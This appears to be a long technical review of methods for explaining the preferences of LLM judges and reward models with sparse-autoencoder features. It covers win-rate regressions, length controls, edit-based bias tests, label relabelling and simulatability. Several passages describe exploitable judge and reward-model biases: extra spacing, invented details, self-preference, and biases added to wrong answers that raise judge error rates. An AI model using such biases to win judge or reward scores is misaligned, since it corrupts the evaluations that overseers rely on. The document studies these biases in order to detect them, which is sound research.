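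However, using a feature to steer a model is different from using it to predict a judge's verdicts. Amplifying a "refusal" feature might reliably make a model refuse even if refusals don't affect the verdicts, and a feature could predict them without being able to steer anything. The study is therefore only weak evidence against a general conflict between readability and usefulness.

If most of the extra 0.18 of AUC for LLM judges comes from a few dozen preferences that change with the type of request, researchers could recover it with features that describe the prompt and response together, and Rudin's position would hold. If it comes from hundreds of tiny effects, Breiman would be right even if every feature had a clear name, because no list short enough to read would predict the verdicts as well.

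## What a readable feature says about the judge

Unlike an AUC, a described feature identifies a property that people can approve of or object to. A developer who learns that a judge favours refusals can decide whether that suits the task, and change the judge or its instructions if it doesn't. Described features can also show that a judge and a group of people have opposite preferences, even if both are equally predictable and so have the same AUC.

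### From a regression weight to a win rate

Logistic regression weights are hard to interpret because they are in log-odds and depend on the scale of the activations. Movva and colleagues therefore convert each weight into a Δ win-rate, the change in a response's predicted chance of winning when it has the feature and the other response does not. Wedgwood and colleagues use the same measure.

The calculation for feature $j$ drops every pair on which the feature is zero. For the remaining pairs it keeps only the sign of the activation, with $D_{ij} = 1$ if response A has more of the property and $D_{ij} = 0$ if B does. A logistic regression then predicts the verdict from this sign and from $x_i$, the difference in word count, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

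$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\alpha_j + \beta_j D_{ij} + \gamma_j x_i)$$

The last step computes each pair's prediction twice, as $p_i(1)$ with $D$ set to 1 and as $p_i(0)$ with $D$ set to 0. It leaves the length difference alone and averages the change over the $n_j$ pairs:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i \big[p_i(1) - p_i(0)\big]$$

When two responses are equally long, the length term is zero. With an intercept of 0 and a feature coefficient of 0.5, the predicted chance is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$ if the feature is in A and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ if it is in B, a difference of 12 percentage points.

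In this example, A still wins half the time when B has the feature, which would be odd for a judge with no position bias. If the order is random, the feature should help B as much as it helps A, which requires $\alpha = -\beta/2$. A's chance of winning is then 0.562 when A has the feature and 0.438 when B has it, still 12 points apart. So a Δ win-rate of 12 points usually means the response with the feature wins about 56% of the time, rather than 62%.

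The average also depends on how lopsided the pairs are. If A is so much longer that $\alpha + \gamma x = 2$, the same coefficient of 0.5 moves the prediction only from 0.881 to 0.924, or 4 points. Two judges can therefore have the same coefficient but different Δ win-rates if one gives more weight to length.

### What the length control does and doesn't remove

With the length term, the coefficient for concrete rules reflects comparisons between pairs with similar differences in length, so a preference for long responses isn't mistaken for a preference for concrete rules. But if the judge favors rules because they add substance, and that substance makes responses longer, the length term also absorbs part of the rules' real effect.

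Nothing except length is held fixed. The main text of Wedgwood and colleagues describes the regression as holding other features constant, but the formula in their appendix contains one feature and the length difference. Imagine a judge that cares only about numbered lists and picks the response with a list 60% of the time. If the more concrete response has the list in 80% of pairs and its rival has it in the rest, the concrete response wins

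$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$$

of the time. Concreteness would have a Δ win-rate of 12 points with no influence on the judge at all. Putting both features in one regression would expose this. Movva and colleagues ran such a check on LMArena, where avoiding sexual descriptions lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. The effect persisted when they controlled for the refusal feature, and it didn't change when they removed the 8.8% of pairs that contained an explicit refusal.

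Using only the sign also has a drawback, because a pair with a weak activation counts as much as one with a strong activation. Wedgwood tested the descriptions only on strong activations, so the Δ win-rate covers many pairs on which nobody checked that the description fits.

Wedgwood and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap of 1,000 resamples. For each resample, they rescale the lengths and refit the regression. They report the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting values as a 90% interval. A rough calculation gives an interval of ±3 points for a feature active on about 3,500 pairs, the average for this SAE. The interval doesn't account for a wrong description or a missing control.

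### Where the judges and people differ

The table shows the features on which Wedgwood and colleagues highlight a difference between the judges and the human raters in the combined dataset, with the descriptions shortened.

| Feature | Δ win-rate of the judges compared with people |
|---|---|
| Fulfils a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing | About 4 points lower for Claude, closer for the other two |
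| Fulfils an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing | About 6 points lower for Claude and GPT |
| Expresses a personal stance without AI disclaimers | Negative for Claude only |
| Concrete structures and measurable processes, not flexibility or uncertainty | Positive for all three judges, negative for people |
| Personal growth and resilience, not emotions, empathy or spirituality | Negative for everyone, at least 7 points lower for the judges |

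The main finding, that LLM judges favour refusals more than people do, rests on the first two rows. It holds for claude-sonnet-4.5 on both rows and for gpt-5.1 on one, while Wedgwood and colleagues give no figure for gemini-3-flash-preview on the harmful requests. A gap of 4 points is also close to what sampling error could produce. Claude and the human raters judged the same pairs and agreed on 68% of them, so the 90% interval for the gap would be about ±3 points for a feature of average frequency. With 18 described features and three judges, there are 54 possible gaps, and if none were real, about five of the 90% intervals would still exclude zero.

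Noise in the human choices could explain some of the larger gaps. If people make random errors on a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs, their Δ win-rates are multiplied by about $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Suppose the feature for personal growth had a Δ win-rate of −14 points for a judge and −7 for people. Random errors on a quarter of the human choices would produce that gap even if the judge and people had the same underlying preference. But random errors can't reverse a sign, so the result on concreteness is better evidence of a real disagreement than any gap between two negative numbers.

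A disagreement with people isn't necessarily a fault in the judge. The pooled data include LMArena, where the effect of a refusal was −31 points. In the pairs with large values of that feature, Movva and colleagues found correct refusals of toxic requests paired with responses that often contained unsafe content. A judge that matched those voters would be worse for most purposes. Someone has to decide whether the judge's preference or people's preference is better, and a readable description of the feature makes that decision possible.

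Wedgwood and colleagues also use a feature to study self-enhancement bias, a judge's preference for responses from models like itself. gpt-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI models at a rate 12 points higher than people did. In about 25% of the cases where it chose the OpenAI response and people did not, the feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active for the OpenAI response. Wedgwood and colleagues think this probably explains some of the discrepancy, but their explanation is hard to assess without knowing how often the feature is active in other cases. Also, because gpt-5.1 favors fulfilling harmful requests less than people do, the feature can explain only the cases where the OpenAI response was the one that refused.

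### Legal advice on Reddit

The largest gaps come from a separate analysis of Reddit comments, with gpt-5.1 as the only judge. In the legal advice forum, gpt-5.1's Δ win-rate was about 16 points higher than Reddit users' on two features: giving detailed advice that goes beyond telling the user to contact the police, and clarifying facts or formal processes instead of suggesting lawsuits or surveillance technology. Users also gave high ratings to automated comments that point to outside resources, while gpt-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. In a forum for academics, users preferred short, informal comments and gpt-5.1 preferred long, formal ones.

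Wedgwood and colleagues don't explain why gpt-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Reversing all its verdicts would raise agreement to about 70%, roughly its agreement with people on the combined dataset. Reddit users and gpt-5.1 may really have opposite preferences. The labels could also have been swapped during data preparation, in which case every Δ win-rate for Reddit users has the wrong sign. For example, if the true values were +8 for both, a swap would change the Reddit value to −8 and create the whole 16-point gap.

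Movva and colleagues' own analysis of Reddit data provides some evidence against a swap. In it, informal language or slang raised a comment's win rate by 7 points, which fits the preference for informal comments among the academics. However, that figure covers many forums and doesn't bear on lawsuits or the police. Comparing a few dozen of the legal pairs with the original vote counts would show whether there was a swap.

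The discussion above uses only a small part of the feature set. Of the 32 features learned from the combined dataset, 14 have no description that passed, so they can't be used to support any statement about the judges. Five of the other 18 appear in the table.

### When a feature stands in for something else

Movva and colleagues note that their features correlate with people's choices but may not affect them. In Community Alignment, for instance, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The examples suggest this was because the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. The dataset's responses came from a model told to give answers with diverse values, so an eco-friendly answer could turn up whether or not anyone had asked for one. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators describe themselves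 as centrist or left-leaning.

Here it would be wrong to conclude that the judge dislikes sustainability, even though the description is accurate and the effect is large. A larger dataset of the same kind would make the estimate of the effect more precise but would not correct that conclusion. The effect still matters to anyone who trains a model on the judge's choices, because the model may learn to penalise sustainability on prompts where it is relevant.

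### Changing one property and judging again

A more direct test is to edit a response to add or remove one property and see whether the score changes. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) did this with Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. A language model proposed properties that seemed to earn high rewards. Other models added each property to existing responses with as few changes as possible, and the researchers measured the average change in reward. They counted a property as a bias if the reward model preferred the edited version and claude-sonnet-4.5, standing in for human judgement, preferred the original. On new prompts, 10 of the 17 candidates met both conditions.

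On questions about politics, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. In the search that led to this finding, spelling mistakes and repeated words lowered the reward while extra spacing raised it, so a feature described as "careless typing" would have combined effects with opposite signs. The reward model also favoured invented details about made-up events, which raised the score by 2.5 on average, while claude-sonnet-4.5 chose the version with the invented details only 16% of the time. The 16% figure is the result of an intervention test on an LLM judge, and claude-sonnet-4.5 is one of the three judges that Wedgwood and colleagues studied.

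The weak point of this design is that rewriting a response to change one property can change others too. Wang and colleagues used three models from different companies as rewriters, told them to keep the length about the same, and had one of them, gpt-5-mini, rate the edits. Most edits scored 9 or 10 out of 10. Even so, one of their examples takes the refusal "I can't help with that" and adds a suggestion to speak to a mental health professional, which lengthens the response from 5 words to 18. A higher reward might come from the suggestion, the length, or having something to offer. The study also covers only one family of reward models.

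*RATE* (2024) offers a partial remedy. It estimates the effect of a property on reward by rewriting each response twice and comparing the two rewrites, rather than comparing the original with a rewrite. If the rewriter also tidies the grammar, it does so in both texts.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o name behaviours that could explain why a reward model scored one response above another. The paper then tested each explanation twice, by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and by removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its reward. Across three reward models, 46–50% of the explanations passed the addition test, 44–47% passed the removal test, and 35–38% passed both. If the two results were independent, only 20–23% would pass both, so a good part of the successes are probably real. But most of the explanations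 failed at least one test, even though GPT-4o had seen both responses.

An explanation of one pair is more likely to reflect coincidence than a Δ win-rate averaged over thousands. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent stand-in such as sustainability, so Wedgwood's features need the same kind of test. Researchers could take 500 responses for each of the 18 described features, write one version of each response with the property and one without, and ask the judge to compare the two in both orders. This would take 18,000 verdicts per judge, fewer than the 27,734 in the original study. The property would have to be relevant to some of the prompts. Adding a paragraph on sustainability to an answer about cheap flights might well make the answer lose, and the test would then confirm the effect without correcting the interpretation.

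### Adding a property to the wrong answer

BiasScope, a system by Lai and colleagues, tests LLM judges with an intervention of this kind, adding each suspected bias to the wrong answer in a pair. Verdicts alone can't separate bias from quality, but the pairs in JudgeBench have an objectively correct answer, so a shift towards the wrong one is a mistake regardless of taste. Across seven open models, the biases that BiasScope kept raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%.

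Length accounts for much of the effect in a check on RewardBench, another set of answer pairs with a known better answer. The rewritten wrong answers were about a third longer than the originals, so Lai and colleagues cut them back to the original length and repeated the test. They did the same with answers that had only been padded.

| Wrong answer given to the judge | Error rate, Llama | Error rate, Mistral |
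|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| With an added bias | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| With an added bias, cut to length | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Padded, cut to length | 24.6% | 29.9% |

Cutting the answers reduces the average rise in the error rate from about 21 points to 2.2. This probably understates the effect, because cutting off the end of an answer makes it worse and may remove the added bias. After cutting, the padded answers fooled the judges less often than the originals did, which shows that cutting makes answers worse. Compared with these cut padded answers, the added biases raise the error rate by about 5 points. The effect of content alone is therefore more likely to be a few points than twenty.

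BiasScope's count of biases per model is less reliable than the average effect it reports. It keeps a bias if the error rate rises at all, without testing for significance, so a property with no effect has close to an even chance of being kept. Lai and colleagues also measure the average rise on the same questions they used to select biases, which inflates it somewhat. The rewriting occasionally turned a wrong answer into a right one, but the share of pairs in which both answers matched rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%, too little to explain a rise of 6.9 points.

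### Relabelling the pairs that a feature picks out

Movva and colleagues changed the recorded choices instead of the responses. On LMArena, their refusal feature is strongest on pairs where one response refuses and the other provides unsafe content, and people mostly chose the unsafe one. They took up to 1,000 pairs where this feature was largest, swapped the winner and the loser, and trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%. Its accuracy on other subjects, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

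This is good evidence that these labels had been making the reward model unsafe, and that the feature can find them. Movva and colleagues don't report what happens when 1,000 random labels are swapped, but random swaps add noise, which should pull the accuracy towards 25% and not well past it. A more demanding comparison would have a language model search for refusals and swap those labels. That might work just as well, but someone would first have to know that refusals are the problem, whereas the feature pointed to them without anyone specifying what to look for.

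Recomputing the LMArena ratings with these altered labels moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. One could recompute a ranking based on an LLM judge's verdicts in the same way, for any feature that its users consider a bias.

Relabelling can't show why the original annotators chose as they did. Swapping a label reverses the preference on every difference between the two responses at once, including length, tone and how much of the request each one dealt with. The annotators may have wanted the unsafe content, resented being refused, or been testing which chatbot would comply. The reward model would have learned the same preference in all three cases, and the swap would have corrected it equally well.

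## Predicting verdicts from the descriptions alone

A described feature can reveal one of a judge's preferences, but the two usual measures don't show how much of the judge's behaviour the descriptions explain together. Wedgwood and colleagues calculate the AUC from all 32 features, including those nobody could describe, and count the readable features separately. A set of features can therefore do well on both measures even if the readable ones predict almost nothing about the judge's verdicts.

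Such a set would be easy to build from their own methods by combining the plain SAE's 18 readable features, the difference between the bottleneck network's scores for the two responses, and 13 unreadable SAE features to fill the remaining places. It would have 18 readable features and an AUC of about 0.81 for gpt-5.1, matching the best result on each measure. But the improvement over the plain SAE would come from the network's score, and a reader would learn nothing more about the judge.

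### Replacing activations with labels

The remedy is to predict the verdict using only the descriptions. A reader, who may be a person or a language model, does the grader's job from the fidelity test on every pair, without seeing the activation or the verdict. The reader's answers $g_{ij}$ for description $j$ on pair $i$ (+1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for neither) then replace the activations in the regression:

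$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha + \sum_{j\ \text{described}} \beta_j\, g_{ij}\Big)$$

The AUC on new pairs measures how well the descriptions predict the judge's verdicts. Features without a description are excluded. For the flatmate pair, a reader would probably choose A for concrete rules and numbered lists, and B for sympathy and hedged advice. The labels would be +1, +1, −1 and −1, regardless of activation size. If the judge chose A because of the fine for missed turns, none of the four labels would reflect that reason.

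Labelling 10,000 pairs with 18 descriptions would take 180,000 short answers. Movva and colleagues did something similar in their study of human feedback. To compare features across datasets, they had gpt-5-mini apply a feature's description to 10,000 random pairs from each dataset, and found that flippant jokes help on Reddit but hurt in HH-RLHF. However, they used these labels only to estimate the effects of individual features. They calculated their average AUC of 0.672 from the activations.

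### Why two good correlations aren't enough

A description can match a feature that predicts the verdict without predicting the verdict itself. Suppose a feature responds to both numbered lists and safety warnings, but the verdict depends only on the warnings. The description "uses numbered lists" could match the feature fairly well and still be useless for predicting the verdict.

Some algebra shows how good the two correlations would have to be. Let $Z$ be the feature, $Y$ the verdict and $D$ the label from the description, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If $f$ is the correlation between $D$ and $Z$, and $p$ is the correlation between $Z$ and $Y$, then

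$$D = fZ + \sqrt{1-f^2}\,E, \qquad Y = pZ + \sqrt{1-p^2}\,U$$

where $E$ and $U$ are the parts of the label and the verdict that have no correlation with the feature. Multiplying the two equations and averaging gives

$$\mathrm{corr}(D,Y) = fp + e\sqrt{(1-f^2)(1-p^2)}$$

where $e$ is the correlation between $E$ and $U$, which can be anything from −1 to 1. In the worst case, $e = -1$, the result is positive only if $f^2p^2 > (1-f^2)(1-p^2)$, which simplifies to

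$$f^2 + p^2 > 1$$

Real features fall far short of this condition. With a fidelity of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.2 between feature and verdict, the sum of squares is 0.13, and the description's correlation with the verdict could be anywhere from −0.87 to 0.99. At a fidelity of 0.33, the average for Movva and colleagues' SAE features, the feature's correlation with the verdict would have to exceed 0.94 to meet the condition.

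The extremes are unlikely in practice. If the description's errors have nothing to do with the verdict, $e$ is zero and the correlation is $fp$, or 0.06 in the example. The same shrinkage applies to a Δ win-rate. Suppose a feature has a Δ win-rate of 12 points, and a reader using its description picks the same response as the feature on 66% of pairs, which is about the pass mark in Wedgwood's test. If the reader's mistakes are random, the Δ win-rate calculated from the labels is only

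$$(2 \times 0.66 - 1) \times 12 \approx 4 \text{ points}$$

So a description can pass the fidelity test and lose two thirds of the feature's effect.

### What HypotheSAEs proves

This step has a formal guarantee, but under stricter conditions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method that searches texts for properties that predict an outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks. It trains an SAE on text embeddings, uses Lasso to select predictive features, and has a language model describe each one.

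Their guarantee is for yes/no features. Let $Z$ now be 1 if a feature is active on a text, and $\hat Z$ be 1 if the text contains the concept in the feature's description. The outcome $Y$ lies between 0 and 1. The separation score is the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the property:

$$S(\hat Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat Z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat Z = 0]\,\big|$$

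$S(Z)$ is the same for the feature itself. Precision, the counterpart of recall, is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the feature. Movva and colleagues prove that

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z = 0], \Pr[Z = 0])}$$

A description of a predictive feature must therefore be predictive too if $\delta$ is smaller than the feature's separation score. Suppose the feature is active on 10% of texts, and its description has recall and precision of 0.8. Then $\delta$ is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which is too large to guarantee a predictive description for a feature with a separation of 0.16. That would require recall and precision above about 0.86. Only one of the 15 significant descriptions that HypotheSAEs found for headlines had a separation above 0.16.

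The proposition covers separation scores, not correlations or AUCs, though the paper suggests that similar results hold for other measures of predictiveness. The proposition doesn't conflict with the bound above. If the feature, the label and the outcome are all yes/no variables that split evenly, $S(Z)$ equals $p$ and $\delta$ equals $1-f$, so the guarantee requires $f + p > 1$. This is easier to satisfy than $f^2 + p^2 > 1$, because yes/no labels can only be wrong in one way. But 0.3 and 0.2 are still far too low, so for features like Wedgwood's, the pairs still have to be labelled and the AUC measured.

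### The same features with better and worse descriptions

An experiment in the HypotheSAEs paper shows how much a description's wording matters. Movva and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted the star ratings of Yelp restaurant reviews and generated ten descriptions of each. They scored every description by its F1, a combination of precision and recall, on 100 texts with strong activations and 100 with weak ones. Across the 20 features, the median F1 was 0.79 for the best description and 0.53 for the worst.

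They then had GPT-4o-mini label 10,000 new reviews using only the descriptions, and predicted the ratings from the labels. Labels from the best descriptions explained 76% of the variance in ratings ($R^2 = 0.76$), and labels from the worst explained 61%. Both sets described the same 20 features, so any measure based on the activations would have given them the same score.

For one feature, the best description, about disputes over bills or refunds, had an $R^2$ of 0.10 on its own, while the worst, about the restaurant responding to a complaint, had an $R^2$ of 0.003. For 17 of the 20 features, the description with the higher F1 also predicted better, so fidelity is a useful but imperfect guide to which description to keep.

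HypotheSAEs also measures where predictive power disappears between the embeddings and the descriptions:

- For headlines, most of the loss comes from replacing the embeddings with SAE features, which lowers the AUC by 0.08.
- For Yelp, most of it comes from replacing the activations of 20 features with labels, which lowers $R^2$ by 0.06.
- For speeches in the US Congress, the labels predict the speaker's party as well as the activations do, and the only loss comes from cutting 4,096 features to 20.

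These losses from description are smaller than the product rule $fp$ might suggest. One reason may be that the features overlap, while the rule applies to one description at a time. Six of the 15 significant Yelp descriptions are about staff or service, so when a reader mislabels a review on one of them, the others can make up for the error.

### Does a bottleneck keep its advantage in words?

The paper compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods, using labels from 20 descriptions for each. NLParam resembles Wedgwood's bottleneck. It trains a neural network with a narrow layer to predict the outcome, has a language model propose descriptions for the units in that layer, and keeps a description only if its labels improve the prediction. HypoGeniC has a language model propose descriptions from labelled examples, and BERTopic groups the texts into topics.

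| Method | Headlines, AUC | Yelp, $R^2$ | Congress, AUC | Significant descriptions (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 45 |
| NLParam | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 24 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 20 |
| BERTopic | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 23 |

HypotheSAEs beats NLParam on all three tasks, whereas in Wedgwood's comparison, which uses activations, the bottleneck does far better than the SAE. The most relevant task is Headlines, which is to predict which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks. Both methods had the full training set for Headlines, but on the other two tasks NLParam trained on at most 20,000 texts, while HypotheSAEs trained on 200,000 for Yelp and 114,000 for Congress.

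This is only indirect evidence about LLM judges, because the outcome was clicks rather than verdicts, and because NLParam revises its descriptions over several rounds, which Wedgwood and colleagues don't do. But it does show that a network trained on the outcome can predict it less well than an SAE when predictions are made from the descriptions alone. If the same were true of LLM judges, much of the bottleneck's 0.18 lead over PCA would be of no use to someone reading the descriptions.

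### Principles proposed by a language model

Some methods predict verdicts using only text, without activations. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model sees individual pairs of responses with the winner marked and proposes principles that could explain the choice. The method then clusters and ranks these principles. To predict verdicts, a language model labels each pair by deciding which response fits each principle better.

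Movva and colleagues controlled for length and found that 43 of 50 SAE features and 28 of 50 principles were significant. The difference was largest on Reddit, where 10 SAE features and 4 principles were significant. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, each method had eight. When each dataset's regression included all 20 features from both methods, 34 SAE features and 21 principles were significant in total, so each method found some preferences that the other missed.

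The comparison probably favours the SAE. Movva and colleagues describe labelling the pairs for the principles, but not for the SAE features, which appear to enter the regression as activations. Activations record how strong a difference is and include anything the description leaves out, so the features should reach significance more easily than they would as labels. Labelling the same pairs with the 50 SAE descriptions would make the test fair, and the count might well fall below 43.

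The descriptions themselves are another reason to prefer the SAE. On LMArena, the SAE found that people prefer unsafe responses and Markdown formatting. None of the principles suggested either preference, and one of the significant ones was "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity".

Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, also have a language model propose concepts. They then relate the concepts to preferences with a white-box regression, whose weights anyone can inspect. The regression gives each concept a general effect and a separate adjustment for each domain, so it could capture a preference that reverses between practical advice and messages of condolence.

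### Rules for judges of harmful content

Two other methods explain models that label a single text as safe or harmful, instead of choosing between two responses. The first, GloVE, condenses explanations of individual decisions into a short set of rules (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025, *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*).

In one of the paper's examples, a judge wrongly labels a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. A separate language model proposes concepts for and against that decision. LIME, which estimates how much each word affects a decision, then finds the words that mattered, and another model discards concepts those words don't support. The remaining explanation is that the judge found the question harmful because of the severed heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context. GloVE groups similar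 concepts from many such explanations and replaces each group with a more general concept, as long as the original concepts imply it.

The paper measures the accuracy of the final rules, which it also calls fidelity, by how often they reach the same decision as the judge. For the judge GraniteGuardian, accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 on seven datasets and averaged 0.85. GELPE, an earlier method that fits rules to the words in the text, averaged 0.52. For a second judge, LlamaGuard, GELPE was more accurate than the paper's rules on AgentHarm, HarmBench, OpenAIMod and SST. The largest gap was on OpenAIMod, where GELPE scored 0.68 and the paper's rules scored 0.57.

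Accuracy is a risky measure here because it depends on how often the judge labels texts "harmful". If a judge labels 97% of the texts in a dataset "harmful", the rule "everything is harmful" is 97% accurate without explaining how the judge tells texts apart.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead use simple models to predict an annotator's labels from the concepts present in a text. They call these Annotator Policy Models. To get the concepts, they had GPT-4o list safety-related words and phrases from a dataset of harmful and harmless responses, then merged similar ones into 483 concepts, such as ammunition. An embedding model measures how close each text is to each concept, and a concept counts as present if its score passes a cut-off. Each text has about ten concepts present. The predictive model is either a logistic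 regression with no negative weights or a list of rules, and both treat a text as safe unless some concept provides evidence of harm.

These models predict the labels of LLM annotators with over 80% accuracy. Oesterling and colleagues also report that the models correctly predict how annotators respond to edited texts, and recover differences that the researchers deliberately built into the annotators' policies. These tests are harder than predicting more labels of the same kind, because a concept that only correlates with the real cause should predict poorly on edited texts.

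Using an embedding model instead of a reader makes it practical to label texts for 483 concepts, but the labels no longer follow strictly from the concepts' wording. The model might place a text about hunting licences close to "ammunition" even if the text never mentions ammunition. A person who read the text and applied the same list would label it differently and could predict a different verdict.

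### Leakage through the labels

Labels can also contain information that isn't in the description, which is called leakage (a different problem from test verdicts leaking into training). It is most severe when the reader gives a probability instead of a plain answer. Suppose response A has a numbered list in each of 100 pairs and B never does. For the description "uses numbered lists", a reader model gives A a probability of 0.91 when A is the longer response and 0.89 when it is the shorter. If the judge always picks the longer response, these probabilities predict its verdicts with an AUC of 1, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If each probability is rounded to the answer "A", the labels are the same for every pair and the AUC is 0.5. Someone who saw only the first AUC would wrongly conclude that lists explain all of the judge's verdicts.

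Activations can leak information in the same way, since the difference between 1.8 and 1.2 on "gives concrete rules" may depend on length, tone or topic. Oesterling and colleagues use yes/no concepts, which avoids graded values, though the reason they give is that people find a rule about whether a concept is present easier to understand than a function of similarity scores.

Four regressions on the same verdicts would show where a feature set's predictive power comes from:

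| Inputs to the regression | What a drop from the row above means |
|---|---|
| Activations of all 32 features | |
| Activations of the described features | The features without descriptions helped to predict the verdict |
| Signs of those activations | The sizes of the activations helped |
| Labels from the descriptions | The labels miss something that the signs contain |

The AUC can also rise in the last row. If a feature for numbered lists is zero on many pairs that differ in their use of lists, a reader will label those pairs too. When the judge generally favors lists, the extra labels improve the prediction.

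Plain labels reduce leakage but don't prevent it. The reader is usually a language model with its own preferences, and if it can't decide which response is "more thoughtful", it may pick the one it prefers. The judge will often prefer the same one, so the reader's errors will correlate with the verdict and $e$ will be above zero. A simple check is to include a few descriptions that fit neither response, such as "mentions a volcano" for pairs about housework. The right answer for these is "neither", so if the reader's labels on them predict the verdict, its preferences are affecting its labels.

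Arnaudo and colleagues use "leakage" differently, to mean how far the scores for one feature also reflect other features. To measure it, they generated 200 cover letters with 18 known properties, such as years of experience and school prestige. They kept the properties almost uncorrelated, so any strong correlation between a feature's scores and a second property is a flaw in the scoring. The experiment also distinguishes features that only track a property from those that also name it correctly. In real responses, properties correlate (concrete advice tends to contain more lists, for example), so researchers can't tell this kind of leakage from a true association without a test that uses planted properties.

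### Descriptions that restate the verdict

A description that amounts to "the better response" can predict the verdict very well. For example, HypoGeniC beat HypotheSAEs by 0.02 in $R^2$ at predicting Yelp ratings, but one of HypoGeniC's best descriptions, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", had an $R^2$ of 0.67 on its own. Movva and colleagues object that this description essentially restates the rating.

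The problem would be worse with LLM judges. gpt-5.1 and gemini-3-flash-preview agree on about 82% of pairs, and both split their verdicts almost evenly between A and B. The single label "preferred by gemini-3-flash-preview" would therefore have an AUC of about 0.82 for gpt-5.1, slightly higher than the whole bottleneck network's 0.81. A reader model that labels pairs with the description "gives the more helpful answer" is in effect another judge, and could do almost as well, even though nobody would learn anything from that short, readable description.

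A high AUC from descriptions is therefore informative only if the descriptions don't judge the responses' merit. Oesterling and colleagues apply a similar rule when they build their list of concepts. A concept may record that a text mentions a weapon, but not that the mention is harmful, so any difference between two annotators' models reflects how the annotators judge the same facts. For pairs of responses, one could remove descriptions that contain words such as "better", "helpful" or "appropriate" and recalculate the AUC.

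### Asking a reader to predict the judge

In all of these methods, a regression or a set of rules turns the labels into a prediction. The alternative is to give a reader the whole explanation and ask which response the judge will choose. The reader's accuracy is called simulatability. Because the reader also has to combine the labels, simulatability depends on the explanation's length as well as its clarity. A person may understand each of 18 descriptions and still be unable to weigh them against each other.

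Rules that work well in a program may do little to help people understand a judge. GloVE's rules reproduced GraniteGuardian's decisions with an average accuracy of 0.85, but in a user study, Gajcin and colleagues found that they only marginally increased comprehension and satisfaction.

Simulatability needs a control group, because people can often guess a verdict without any explanation. Wedgwood's judges agreed with the human choice on 68% to 71% of pairs, so a reader who ignored the explanation and picked the better response would be right about 70% of the time. An accuracy of 72% with the explanation would look much better than guessing, but the explanation would have added only two points. The useful measure is

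$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

A study would need about 1,250 predictions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size, say from 70% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if each person makes several predictions. A language model could supply the predictions cheaply, but its own preferences are even closer to the judge's than people's are. If a model already agrees with the judge on 82% of pairs, the explanation can help only on the other 18%, so testing the model on those pairs separately would show more clearly whether the explanation helps.

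A useful additional test is to give some readers the same explanation with every preference reversed, so that a judge that favors concrete rules appears to disfavor them. Readers who rely on the reversed explanation should predict verdicts less accurately than readers who have none. If accuracy is the same with both versions, readers are ignoring the explanation, and their success with the original is not evidence of its quality.

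## Ways to improve both at once

Wedgwood and colleagues close their paper by naming a next step, which is to optimise along the Pareto frontier between interpretability and predictiveness. A method is on this frontier if no other method dominates it. With $R$ for a method's number of readable features and $A$ for its AUC, method 1 dominates method 2 if

$$R_1 \ge R_2 \quad\text{and}\quad A_1 \ge A_2,$$

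with at least one of the two strictly greater. Someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to use a dominated method. To choose between two methods on the frontier, they have to decide how much accuracy a readable feature is worth.

### The frontier for gpt-5.1

Three of the five methods are on the frontier for gpt-5.1: the plain SAE (18 readable features, AUC 0.61), the SAE with Lasso (7–17, 0.63) and the bottleneck with an SAE (4–6, 0.81). PCA on the embedding differences (4, 0.63) is not on the frontier, because the bottleneck with an SAE has at least as many readable features and a much higher AUC. PCA on the bottleneck has at most four readable features and, to two decimal places, the same AUC as the bottleneck with an SAE, so at that precision it can at best tie with that method.

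A single number can summarise the whole frontier. On a graph of AUC against readable features, each method covers a rectangle that stretches from a useless method (no readable features, AUC 0.5) to the method's own position. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, compare sets of models by the total area covered, which they call the dominated hypervolume. Wedgwood and colleagues give only ranges for two of the three counts. With the lower ends, the area is

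$$4(0.81-0.5) + (7-4)(0.63-0.5) + (18-7)(0.61-0.5) = 2.84$$

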